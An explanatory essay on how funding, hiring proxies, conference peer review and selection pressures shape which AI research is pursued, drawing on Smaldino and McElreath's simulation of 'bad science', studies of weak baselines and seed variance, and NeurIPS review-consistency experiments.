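# How Incentives, Markets and Bureaucracy Shape Which AI Research Gets Pursued and Funded

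## Who decides which AI research gets done

Artificial intelligence (AI) research takes money, trained people, computing power and the attention of other researchers, and there are more plausible ideas than these can support. Some ideas never get beyond the person who had them. Others grow into a research direction, a line of work that many groups could join or leave, such as neural networks, rule-based systems or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model). Funders, employers, reviewers and users each make part of the choice of which ideas to pursue, often without knowing the others' reasons.

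A language model might learn faster if its training text were ordered from easy to difficult instead of randomly, an idea researchers call curriculum learning. To test this, a doctoral student has to train the same model twice, once on ordered text and once on shuffled text. To trust the result, she should repeat the comparison from several random starting points, and then with larger models, because an effect in a small model can vanish in a big one. Each repeat uses more computer time.

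*What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, an analysis from the American think tank Brookings, names data, skilled people and computing power as the three inputs to modern AI research. A student can get text and do the work herself, but computing power is harder to get. In Canada, according to Brookings, the national platform that allocates processors to academics could meet only a fifth of demand in recent years. So she needs someone to pay for computing power or lend her machines.

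The *Main Track Handbook* of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires researchers to declare outside support for accepted papers. Its examples of funders are government agencies, commercial sponsors, private foundations and charities. Support includes donated hardware and cloud computing as well as cash. The examples leave out investors, since they usually fund research indirectly, by buying part of a company that does it.

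Each funder wants something different in return. A government agency wants work that fits the public purpose of its programme, and reports and publications that account for the money. A company wants something it can use or sell, or staff who could build it. An investor wants the company to become worth more, and cares about the research as far as it helps with that. A philanthropy wants progress on the cause its donors chose. Funders could therefore respond differently to the student's idea, however good or bad it is. A company could be interested at once, because faster training costs less. An agency might fund it if a current call for proposals mentions efficiency, and a foundation concerned with AI safety, for example, would probably pass.

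The student also needs a supervisor who will let her spend a year on it, and later an employer who will hire her to continue. Employers in the field look at what applicants have published and where. Among the job adverts on the NeurIPS website for the 2025 conference, the trading firm Susquehanna asked for a strong publication record at conferences "such as NeurIPS, ICML, or ICLR". A start-up that reconstructs sports events in 3D listed such papers as a way for applicants to stand out, and a university laboratory preferred even remote interns to have them. Firms that advertise at a research conference are likely to care more about papers than most, and several engineering adverts on the same page asked only for experience. But to pursue a research career, the student next needs a conference to accept her work.

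### How AI research gets published

Journal articles count most in most sciences, but computing relies more on conferences. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Computing Research Association (CRA), describes peer-reviewed conferences, often with acceptance rates below 20%, as the field's primary venue, on a par with journals or preferred to them. The three conferences named in the Susquehanna advert are the big general ones in machine learning: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

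AI conferences take submissions and announce decisions on fixed dates. NeurIPS took papers until 6 May 2026 and told authors the outcome on 24 September. ICLR closed for full papers a day later, on 25 September, and its decisions are due on 16 December. An author who is rejected by NeurIPS and accepted by ICLR waits more than seven months for an acceptance. In *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate that much AI research has a useful life of under seven months, and argue that a paper rejected once may no longer look new enough the second time. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* take papers all year round, but work published in journals still goes to conferences for an audience. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track*, NeurIPS (2026) listed 88 journal papers that their authors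 would present at the December meeting.

After the student submits her paper, about three reviewers read it. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, then weighs their scores. Reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. Under the NeurIPS rules, she can answer the reviews in writing but cannot revise the paper during the review. If ordering the text made no difference, she can submit the study as a "negative result", though according to the handbook, authors should expect a high bar for this category.

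Reviewers' time is scarce. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, count 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 and estimate that reviewing them took 184,000 hours, assuming two hours per review. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) points out that venue size also limits how many papers can get in, because most machine-learning conferences promise every accepted paper an in-person presentation. Senior organisers may then turn away papers that reviewers leaned towards accepting. The NeurIPS handbook tells reviewers that they need not match the conference's acceptance rate, so that task falls to someone more senior.

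The student can share her work before review by posting a preprint, a version of the paper that anyone can read online. NeurIPS and ICLR both allow this. Readers can then take up an idea that a conference has rejected. Researchers widely adopted Mamba, a design for language models, despite its rejection, which Chen and colleagues cite as an example of what is wrong with the system.

Acceptance at a conference still brings researchers opportunities that a preprint does not. In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, the conference's chairs say that peer review helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. They argue that the impact of research often shows only years later, and that acceptance is a signal available in the meantime. They also say that reviewers judge both whether a paper's claims are correct, which is mostly objective though laborious to check, and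 whether the finding is significant, which they call "entirely subjective" and dependent on the community's shared taste. The people who decide on a researcher's next grant therefore rely in part on the taste of those who reviewed her last paper.

The last people to judge an idea are its users, who may be other researchers building on it or engineers putting it into a product. Brookings notes that basic and applied work overlap in AI more than in most technologies. Engineers who train models on ordered text find out whether it saves them anything. Before they try it, they usually have only the paper and its scores on benchmarks, the fixed tasks researchers use to compare systems.

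### Incentive, selection and bureaucracy

Suppose the student has one comparison from a small model and wants four more months to repeat it, but the ICLR deadline is three weeks away. If she submits without the repeats, even though she knows a careful study would include them, she is responding to an incentive, a reward or penalty that changes what a person chooses to do.

Suppose instead that she finishes the repeats. When a university advertises a post, she has one paper and a rival has five quicker ones, so the rival gets the job. The field has lost a careful researcher even though she never changed how she worked, and the rival will train the next students. This is an example of selection, in which some methods, people or organisations survive and are copied more than others, whether or not anyone changes their behaviour on purpose.

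Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that poor research methods can spread even if no scientist deliberately responds to incentives. They compare this to giraffes, whose necks grew longer over generations because long-necked animals got more food and left more offspring, without any giraffe having to stretch. Research habits can evolve in the same way if they vary between laboratories, affect who succeeds, and pass from scientists to the students they train. If publication decides who succeeds, habits that produce publications will spread. In their simulation of this process, no scientist ever cheats. They suspect that in real science some people respond to rewards while others do their honest best inside a system that favours poor methods, but they consider the evidence too thin to say in what proportion.

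Companies also go through market selection, in which research survives if it helps the organisation paying for it to make sales or raise money. If the student founds a start-up and fails to raise money while a faster competitor succeeds, her way of working disappears along with the firm.

A submission limit could also keep her study from being reviewed. Under the rules for the 2027 edition of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, an author with no paper yet accepted there or at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS may appear on at most three submissions. If she is still over the limit at the final deadline, the organisers reject the excess at random, without review. Her careful paper could be rejected this way without anyone breaking a rule or making a mistake. This is an example of bureaucracy, in which offices, panels and written rules determine decisions, and officials answer more for following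 procedure than for how the research turns out.

Such rules can reasonably be defended because a written rule treats strangers alike and saves reviewers' time. ICLR's chairs, who adopted a stricter limit of one paper for teams without a qualified reviewer, report that about a fifth of the 2026 submissions came from such teams. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a member of the programme committee. The chairs also say that many of the papers were excellent, so a limit means that some good papers go unread.

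The remedy depends on which of these processes is at work. A lecture on good methods or a later deadline may help someone who cuts corners under pressure, but it does little for a careful researcher who already follows the advice and still isn't hired. To keep careful researchers, hiring committees have to change how they judge candidates. The CRA's 2015 memo *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* advises universities to judge them on their best one or two publications. The processes also affect one another, as when a rule creates an incentive. ICLR's chairs concede that their limit gives established researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships", putting their names on work they did not do so that newcomers can submit it.

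### Proxies and Campbell's law

Hardly anyone on a hiring committee can tell how much a candidate's work will matter in ten years, so the committee counts accepted papers or looks at where they appeared. Paper counts, publication venues, citations and benchmark scores are all proxies, which people measure in place of what they care about because doing so is quicker or cheaper. A proxy can be quite informative as long as little depends on it.

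The American psychologist Campbell (2011), in a paper dating from 1976, argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law, although he spoke of two laws, which describe two kinds of damage. The number stops being accurate, and the work itself gets worse.

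Both problems appear in Campbell's example of police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could inflate the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them. They could also distort justice itself by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Staff at an employment office that rated them by how many people they placed in jobs turned to the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on gains in pupils' test scores taught the children the answers to items on the test. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be good indicators where teachers aimed at general competence rather than at the test. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

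Accepted papers fit the pattern because so much depends on them. The organisers of ICLR's blog post track write that competitive and noisy reviewing gives researchers an incentive to oversell their results. If researchers do oversell, acceptance is a weaker sign of good work, and the papers themselves are less reliable. Acceptance may be a weak signal even without overselling. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated three rounds of conference review and found that researchers who had a paper accepted were, on average, only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than the others, which is far too little to tell two candidates apart. The simulated researchers are invented, but the noise in the reviews comes from real experiments. Committees still need some proxy, and one that refused to count papers might judge candidates by the fame of their supervisors instead.

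### The explanation from merit

A simpler explanation for a research direction's growth is that it works. Suppose that ordering the training text cuts training time by a third, and other groups replicate the result. Companies adopt the method to save money, agencies fund extensions of it, reviewers accept the papers because the results hold up, and students choose the topic because they can make progress on it. Money, jobs and publications gather around the direction, much as they would if it were only fashionable. Counting papers or grants is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases, and it would be a mistake to attribute every boom to incentives.

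Some evidence could show whether merit or reward determines which research gets pursued. One kind that would count against merit is a good idea that funders and reviewers turned down, but that worked when somebody later tested it properly. The test must have been possible at the time of the refusal. If the idea needed computers that did not yet exist, the people who rejected it may have judged well. Another kind is a bad idea that kept receiving money for years after trials or users had shown that it failed, when its funders could have known. Timing also helps. If researchers leave a subject when a funder changes its priorities, before any result has gone against the subject, they left because of the funding. If they join at their own expense and against the advice of reviewers, merit is the more likely explanation, and the spread of Mamba after its rejection looks like a case of this.

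It is hard to judge how often funders and reviewers reject good ideas. A good idea that nobody ever funded leaves almost no trace, so the known examples are the ones that eventually found support, and the true number could be much higher. But people also remember the outsider who turned out to be right and forget the many whose proposals deserved rejection, which makes funders and reviewers look worse than they are.

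In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested how consistently reviewers choose papers by giving a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Each time, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. If each committee had picked a quarter of the papers at random, they would have shared only about a quarter of their choices. The reviewers therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but their decisions still depended a great deal on luck.

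The experiment cannot show whether the reviewers were right. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their model, which counts any taste that all readers share as quality, whether or not it is sound. If every reviewer in the field overrated the same direction, the two committees would agree perfectly and the direction would keep growing. Finding that kind of error requires looking at what happened when people used the results. Whether the results worked also depends on what each party wanted from them. If ordered training text saves a company money, it has worked for the company, but the agency or foundation that paid for the early experiments may have wanted something else.

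## How rewards for publishing select research methods

Smaldino and McElreath used a simulation of 100 laboratories to argue that careless methods can spread without anyone cheating. Working through its formulas by hand shows which features a real field would have to share with the simulation to decline in the same way.

### A hundred laboratories

The laboratories test hypotheses, and one hypothesis in ten is true. Smaldino and McElreath think this share, the base rate b = 0.1, may be realistic for some fields but too generous for many others. Each laboratory has a power, W, which is its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is true. It also has an effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes over its methods. Care takes time, so the chance that a laboratory starts a study in any given period is

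h(e) = 1 − 0.2 log10(e).

Care also protects against false positives, which are positive results for false hypotheses. When a hypothesis is false, the chance of a positive result is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

A laboratory could easily achieve high power by declaring every hypothesis true, since it would never miss a true one, but it would also be wrong about every false one. Accordingly, the formula gives an α of 1 when W is 1, regardless of effort.

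Laboratories publish all their positive results and none of their negative ones, and they never change their own methods. After each period, the program picks ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one that has earned the most from its publications. The copy has the original's power and effort, apart from occasional small random changes.

All the laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The table compares one of them with a laboratory of equal power that makes the minimum effort.

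| | Careful (e = 75) | Careless (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in a period | 0.63 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Tests that give a positive result | 12.5% | 68% |
| Positive results that are false | 36% | 88% |
| Papers per 100 periods | 7.8 | 68 |
| True findings per 100 periods | 5 | 8 |

More than a third of even the careful laboratory's published results are false. Of every 1,000 hypotheses it tests, 100 are true and produce 80 positive results, while the 900 false ones produce 45. The careless laboratory gets the same 80 true positives but 600 false ones. It also tests hypotheses faster, so it publishes almost nine times as much, and the simulation copies it much more often. When Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power at 0.8 and let effort vary, effort fell towards its minimum over a million periods.

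The careless laboratory also makes more true discoveries than the careful one, 8 compared with 5, because it runs more studies. But its positive results are very weak evidence. A positive result from the careful laboratory raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 10% to 64%, while one from the careless laboratory raises it only to 12%. A reader would have to retest between eight and nine of the careless laboratory's claims on average to find one true result, but fewer than two of the careful laboratory's. How much harm this does depends on the time and money a retest takes. If it requires a clinical trial lasting years, the careless literature is close to useless. If it takes an afternoon on a rented computer, a field could manage quite well with many quick claims, as long as somebody checked them.

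The extra discoveries arise partly because the formulas let a laboratory reduce its effort without losing power. In practice, careless work often uses small samples, which also miss true effects. The base rate matters too. If half of all hypotheses were true, the careless laboratory would publish less than three times as much as the careful one, and 45% of its positive results would be false. *The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022), a review of such models, describes a version by Stewart and Plotkin in which laboratories can also invest in theory to test likelier ideas. Under many conditions, this turned the decline into an improvement.

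### Replication and penalties

Smaldino and McElreath next let laboratories replicate each other's published findings, under conditions that strongly favoured replication. A laboratory could publish any replication, whatever the result, and earned half as much for it as for a new finding. If the replication failed, the laboratory behind the original claim lost 100 times what the claim had earned. Effort still fell to its lowest level, and fixing replications at 25% or even 50% of all studies only slowed the decline. They cite an estimate that researchers replicate less than 1% of published work in psychology.

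To find out why, Smaldino and McElreath compared careful laboratories with moderately careless ones, whose false-positive rate was 20%. With enough replication, the careful laboratories received more reward on average. But the program copies the laboratory with the highest reward in a group of ten, and those at the very top were careless laboratories whose errors happened to go unchecked. The result therefore depends on how much of the reward goes to the few at the top. Smaldino and McElreath believe science is like this, because permanent posts are scarce and a small group of researchers publishes most of the papers and trains many of the next generation.

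Some evidence suggests that the pressure to publish has grown. Evolutionary biologists whom the French research agency CNRS hired in 2005 had 12.5 publications on average, and those it hired in 2013 had 22. Harm to research methods is harder to show. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers published between 1960 and 2011. Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect that exists, and it depends heavily on sample size. Average power for small effects was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times in four. Power showed no upward trend, although methodologists had complained since 1962 that it was too low.

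Complaints alone evidently did not fix the problem, as one would expect if small studies are rewarded. But small studies are also cheaper, which would keep them common under almost any system of rewards. The recorded level stayed low for decades, whereas the simulation produces a decline. That level is also a loose match for W, which covers everything a laboratory does to reach a positive result and rises to its maximum when allowed to vary in the simulation.

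### Funding rules and publishing reforms

In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) added grants to the simulation. Every study now cost money, and a laboratory that ran out could do no more research until it won a grant. When the funder chose the applicant with the most papers, false-positive rates rose as before. A lottery among all applicants slowed the increase, but the outcome was eventually just as bad, because random grants don't counteract a job market that rewards output. Giving each grant to the most rigorous applicant kept false findings rare, especially when grants were small and laboratories needed many to keep going.

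No real funder can look up a laboratory's false-positive rate, so the researchers also tried rules that require less information. One was a lottery that excluded only laboratories with a false-positive rate above 30%. In many cases this cut the share of false findings in the literature by 60%, compared with an open lottery or with funding by publication record. Officials would only have to recognise very poor methods, which is probably easier than ranking the good ones. Another rule, which gave about a fifth of the grants to the most rigorous applicants and the rest at random, also helped.

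Publishing reforms alone did less. Publishing negative results helped only if they appeared about as often as positive ones and earned as much credit. Better peer review helped only if reviewers caught nearly every error. When reviewers were good but not perfect, journals printed fewer false findings, but laboratories kept producing them. These results may be optimistic, because careful work takes no longer than careless work in the 2019 version. Under the 2016 formula for h, the careless laboratory would still publish 1.6 times as much as the careful one even if every result, positive or negative, were published.

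Some journals already offer registered reports, which remove the advantage of positive results. Reviewers judge the plan before the researchers carry out the study, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. Smaldino and colleagues cite a study by Allen and Mehler that found far more negative results in registered reports than in the literature generally. This suggests that the usual process hides negative results or encourages false positives. Researchers may also choose the format for their riskier ideas, which would fail more often anyway. Registered reports don't make careful studies any quicker, so researchers who work fast still have an advantage.

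### Weak baselines in machine learning

Most of the evidence so far comes from fields where repeating a study means recruiting new participants. In machine learning, code and data are often public, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun an experiment. This ought to make errors easier to catch, but rerunning an experiment does not reveal the most common kind of error.

A typical machine-learning paper claims that a new method beats a baseline, an existing method used for comparison. Most methods have settings that researchers need to tune for each dataset. Suppose the student with the ordered training text spends a month tuning the ordered run and an afternoon tuning the shuffled baseline. Ordering will look better than it is, even though her reported numbers are correct and anyone who reruns her code will get the same ones. Like effort in the simulation, tuning the baseline properly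 takes time and can only reduce her chance of having a positive result to publish, at a conference that sets a high bar for negative ones.

An early and well-documented case concerns recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed neural networks for this task. They requested missing code, waited 30 days, and reproduced the results of seven papers. They then ran each network with its reported best settings and tuned a handful of simple methods for comparison. The simple methods, such as suggesting what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven networks. On one dataset, the best method was to show everyone the same list of the most popular items. The seventh network beat the simple methods but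 did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear one.

One of the six, neural collaborative filtering, had meanwhile become a standard baseline for later papers. Researchers could beat it and report progress without matching the older, simpler methods. They could repeat this weak comparison without any carelessness beyond trusting a well-known paper.

Later studies of recommender systems found similar problems. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural ones. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found that none of the papers it examined on a newer family of models had shared the code for their baselines. *Eval4DiRec* (2026) describes a study by Benigni and colleagues of recommenders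 based on diffusion, a technique best known for generating images. They could fully reproduce only a minority of the results, and well-tuned simpler methods often did better.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of the papers under-reported how well the standard methods perform.

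Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract results from 885 papers about learning from graphs, which are networks such as web pages and the links between them. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method had a score significantly below one that another paper had already reported for it. A paper that reports dozens of scores can easily include one such case, and Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons. Some of the scores may also come from slightly different experiments. But many of the gaps were large. In 38.5% of cases, the better score would have closed at least half the distance between the method and the best one on record. The problem was less common on a group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public list of the best results, which may mean that researchers use fairer baselines when these are easy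 to look up.

Newer methods sometimes win fair comparisons. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) tested baselines that need little computation against published methods that use large language models to classify items in a graph. One baseline came within three percentage points of the best published score, or beat it, on 15 of 24 tasks. Yet the language-model methods were significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks that allowed a statistical test. Podstawski also found code that picked settings by their scores on the test data, which gives a method an unfair advantage. When he reconstructed one such procedure, it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on average.

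*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that many papers by AI agents also compare mainly against older or easier baselines and overlook the most relevant recent work. An AI agent isn't competing for a university post, but it may have learned the habit from the papers in its training data, or it may be bad at searching the literature.

### Lucky runs

A new method can also look good by chance. Training and testing a language model both involve random choices, which depend on a starting number called the seed. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested small language models that various groups had trained to solve mathematics problems. A popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three percentage points. The researchers found that, on small tests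 like this, the same model's scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points.

Several of the groups had started from the same small model, made by the company DeepSeek, and tried to improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Over ten runs, the original model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8. If its scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs would average about 34%. A team that compared the best of its own five runs with an average run of the original could report a gain of more than five points even if its method had no effect.

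The published gains for OpenRS, one set of improved models, were 10 to 15% on several tests. In the retest, its three versions averaged between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, and none was significantly better than the original across the tests. Most of the other variants did no better. The exception was DeepScaleR, which averaged 37.0% and improved on other tests too. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains in models that had not already learned to reason from a larger model. Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, held up well. So the retest separated good methods from bad ones, which the published scores had not done. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* reports that another team, Chandak and colleagues, traced the apparent gains in seven papers on reinforcement learning to starting models whose scores the papers had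 under-reported.

The simulation assumes that careful research is expensive, but in small experiments it often isn't. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that learn from their own answers, lists seven measurement errors and the cost of catching each. Relying on a single training seed would have led to a false conclusion about which of two methods did less damage. Running at least three seeds prevented this for $282, and three of the seven checks cost nothing because they used data the researchers already had. Extra seeds are far more expensive for a large model, since each can cost as much as the original training run.

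Some researchers also catch their own errors. An early analysis for *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) showed gains of about 41 percentage points on three datasets. Tuning the baseline properly reduced the gain to about 18 points on two of them. The paper reports the smaller figures and explains what happened to the larger ones. The laboratories in the simulation can't correct themselves this way because they can't reconsider their methods.

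### Whether the errors last

These studies show that unfair comparisons are common in several parts of machine learning, but not that selection causes them. Haste or ignorance of older work could produce the same comparisons. To show that selection is the cause, someone would have to track whether groups with weak baselines publish more and place more of their students. The simulation also predicts steady decline, whereas some practices in machine learning have improved. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that the share of reproducible papers rose over the years they examined. They think researchers share more code partly because conferences have started to consider reproducibility when they judge papers. If so, selection can favour careful methods when reviewers ask for them.

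A more basic objection is that important findings get corrected anyway. Replicators in the simulation pick published findings at random, whereas real researchers retest those they want to use. An engineer who builds a method into a product will probably notice if it doesn't help. On this view, errors survive mainly in papers that nobody relies on, where they do little damage. The retest of OpenRS and DeepScaleR supports this objection, since it came in the same year as the models.

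Checking published results is also getting easier. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers proposing new deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, write baselines that could run in half an hour on ordinary processors. The typical baseline achieved 95.5% of the published method's improvement over a trivial guess, and on 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published score. The sample includes only studies with public data, and not all the baselines were simple, since some were neural networks. Still, a reviewer with such a tool could demand a decent baseline for every paper. That would bring peer review closer to the standard it had to reach in the 2019 simulation, at least for catching weak baselines. Carelessly produced papers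 would also be less of a problem, because readers could test many claims to find the true ones.

But influential work is not always checked in a way that would expose its faults. Neural collaborative filtering was influential as a baseline, and researchers who need a baseline to beat have little reason to ask whether it is too easy to beat. An error in Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 simulation went uncorrected for more than six years, although the code was public and many papers relied on its conclusions. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how an independent programmer rebuilt the simulation from its written description. The new version matched the old one except in a run where laboratories could pass on a tendency to replicate. Because of a coding error, the original program had ignored each laboratory's own tendency and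 used the starting rate of 1% throughout. In the corrected run, replication rose to nearly 100% of all studies and then fell again, because for a time careless replications were the easiest way to earn credit. Effort still fell to its lowest level. In a *Correction to* the 2016 paper (2023), Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error and kept their conclusions. Rerunning the public code would only have reproduced the mistake, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple code review would have caught it.

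Even a prompt correction of a false finding may have little effect on who gets hired. Smaldino and McElreath point out that a false finding can count permanently towards its authors' publication record. A university may already have hired them because of it, and they will be training students there by the time anyone retests the method.

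## What AI conferences reward

The publications that win AI researchers university posts are mostly conference papers, and conferences receive far more of them than they did a few years ago. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions for 2020 and 21,575 for 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. It received 30,709 for 2026, and ICLR received 19,525 for the same year. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, had more than 30,000 for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an October 2026 report in *Nature* that submissions to ICLR 2027 looked set to exceed 60,000.

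A paper's chance of being accepted has hardly changed. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, or 24.52% of submissions. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the conference's average acceptance rate for 2021 to 2025 at 25.5%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its 2026 submissions, or 39% excluding papers that authors withdrew or organisers rejected without a full review.

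Shan and colleagues think organisers deliberately keep to a familiar acceptance rate. The NeurIPS chairs say they chose papers on scientific merit and accepted fewer than the venue could hold. If organisers do aim for a rate, weak submissions raise everyone else's chance of acceptance. Suppose a conference that accepts a quarter of its 30,000 submissions receives another 10,000 worthless ones. At the same rate, it accepts 10,000 papers instead of 7,500. If reviewers reject all the worthless ones, the chance for the rest rises from 25% to 33%. Shan and colleagues warn that someone could flood a conference with AI-written papers for this purpose, but they report no actual case.

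Growth may still change what is worth working on. NeurIPS accepted 7,900 papers in 2026, so one acceptance there does less to set a job applicant apart, and applicants may need more. Reviewing may also become less predictable, which would make it riskier to spend a year on one paper. The NeurIPS chairs say that they had to appoint many first-time area chairs in 2025, and that some popular topics are too new to have enough experienced reviewers.

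### One slow paper or three quick ones

NeurIPS measured this unpredictability by having two committees review the same papers, which were a tenth of the submissions in 2014 and a final total of 882 papers in 2021. The committees disagreed on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). Most of their agreement was on papers that both rejected, so these figures are consistent with the second committee rejecting half of what the first accepted. Random decisions would have differed on 35% of papers in 2021. Luck mattered even more in the selection of papers for a talk or a "spotlight". Each of the 2021 committees chose between 25 and 29 papers, and they had only three in common.

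Disagreement did not increase between the two experiments, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. This is evidence against the idea that growth by itself makes reviewing noisier, but submissions have more than tripled since 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), written by the chairs who ran the second experiment, concludes that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, while a less selective one would be about as consistent as now.

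Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a model to these experiments to estimate a paper's chance of acceptance from its quality, as readers in general would judge it. The student with the ordered training text could use their estimates to plan her year. She could do a full study, with repeats and larger models, which might rank between the top 3% and the top 10% of submissions, or she could write three quicker papers of lower quality in the same time. The last column of the table assumes that she sends each rejected paper to up to two more conferences, with the same chance of acceptance each time.

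| A year's work | Chance per paper | Expected acceptances | At least one acceptance | At least one talk or spotlight | Expected acceptances with resubmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paper in the top 3–10% | 74% | 0.74 | 74% | 12% | 0.98 |
| Three in the top 10–25% | 51% | 1.53 | 88% | 17% | 2.65 |
| Three in the top 25–50% | 26% | 0.78 | 59% | 6% | 1.78 |
| Three in the bottom half | 5% | 0.15 | 14% | 1% | 0.43 |

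Each decent paper is less likely to be accepted than the very good one, but three decent papers together do better on every other measure. Three mediocre papers get roughly as many acceptances as the very good one at the first attempt, but with a greater risk of getting none, and nearly twice as many after resubmission. The last column is somewhat optimistic, because the papers that fail the first time tend to be the weaker ones in each group, and resubmitting takes months. In general, n quick papers with a chance q each get more acceptances on average than one slow paper with a chance p whenever nq > p. With three quick papers, each needs just over a third of the slow paper's chance.

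Hiring committees that count papers reward a student more for three decent, quick papers than for one slow study, because they give the slow study no more credit than a single quick paper. This would be true even if reviewers could identify the best quarter of papers perfectly. Mediocre papers would be rejected, but the three decent ones would all be accepted. Noisy reviewing adds a second problem by giving papers below the cutoff a good chance of acceptance too.

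In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on the same theme.

Some research is hard to divide into papers. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2026), Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who work on AI for groups such as homeless people and poor farmers. One said that a doctoral student on such a project could spend months on engineering "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper", while fellow students published three papers a year. Another used to "smuggle" field work into methods papers as an application, and spent a lot of effort on technical improvements that "were not that useful". One of the interviewers had added trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers. So the pressure to publish affects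 how people carry out a project as well as whether they start it.

The interviews cannot show how many projects researchers dropped for lack of papers, because Majumdar and colleagues found their participants through publications and were unlikely to reach people who had given up on the field. Majumdar and colleagues also describe obstacles inside the charities and agencies that were supposed to use the systems, which better rewards for researchers would not remove. NeurIPS has tried to make room for less conventional work. At its 2026 conference, authors chose a type of contribution, and reviewers had to judge novelty by the standards of that type, according to *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026).

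### When reviewers adapt too

The student's calculation assumes that reviewers will keep judging papers as they do now. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which both authors and reviewers adapt, whereas only the laboratories evolve in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, designed to please reviewers, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, in which they rely on easily checked signs of merit such as a record score. Within each group, the practice that brings greater rewards spreads.

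If a share y of reviews are by proxy, an author who switches from exploratory to acceptance-oriented research gains

D_A(y) = α + βy.

Here α is the gain when every reviewer is careful. It equals the resources the author saves, plus the value of an acceptance times the difference in the chance of getting one. The term β measures how much the gain grows as proxy assessment spreads.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an acceptance is worth 10 units, exploratory research uses 3 units of resources, and acceptance-oriented research uses 1. Careful reviewers accept 50% of exploratory papers and 20% of the others, while reviewers who use proxies accept 30% and 40%. If all reviewers are careful, exploratory research earns 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2 units and acceptance-oriented research earns 1. If all of them use proxies, exploratory research earns 0 and acceptance-oriented research earns 3. In this example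 α is −1 and β is 4, so acceptance-oriented research earns more when more than a quarter of reviewers use proxies.

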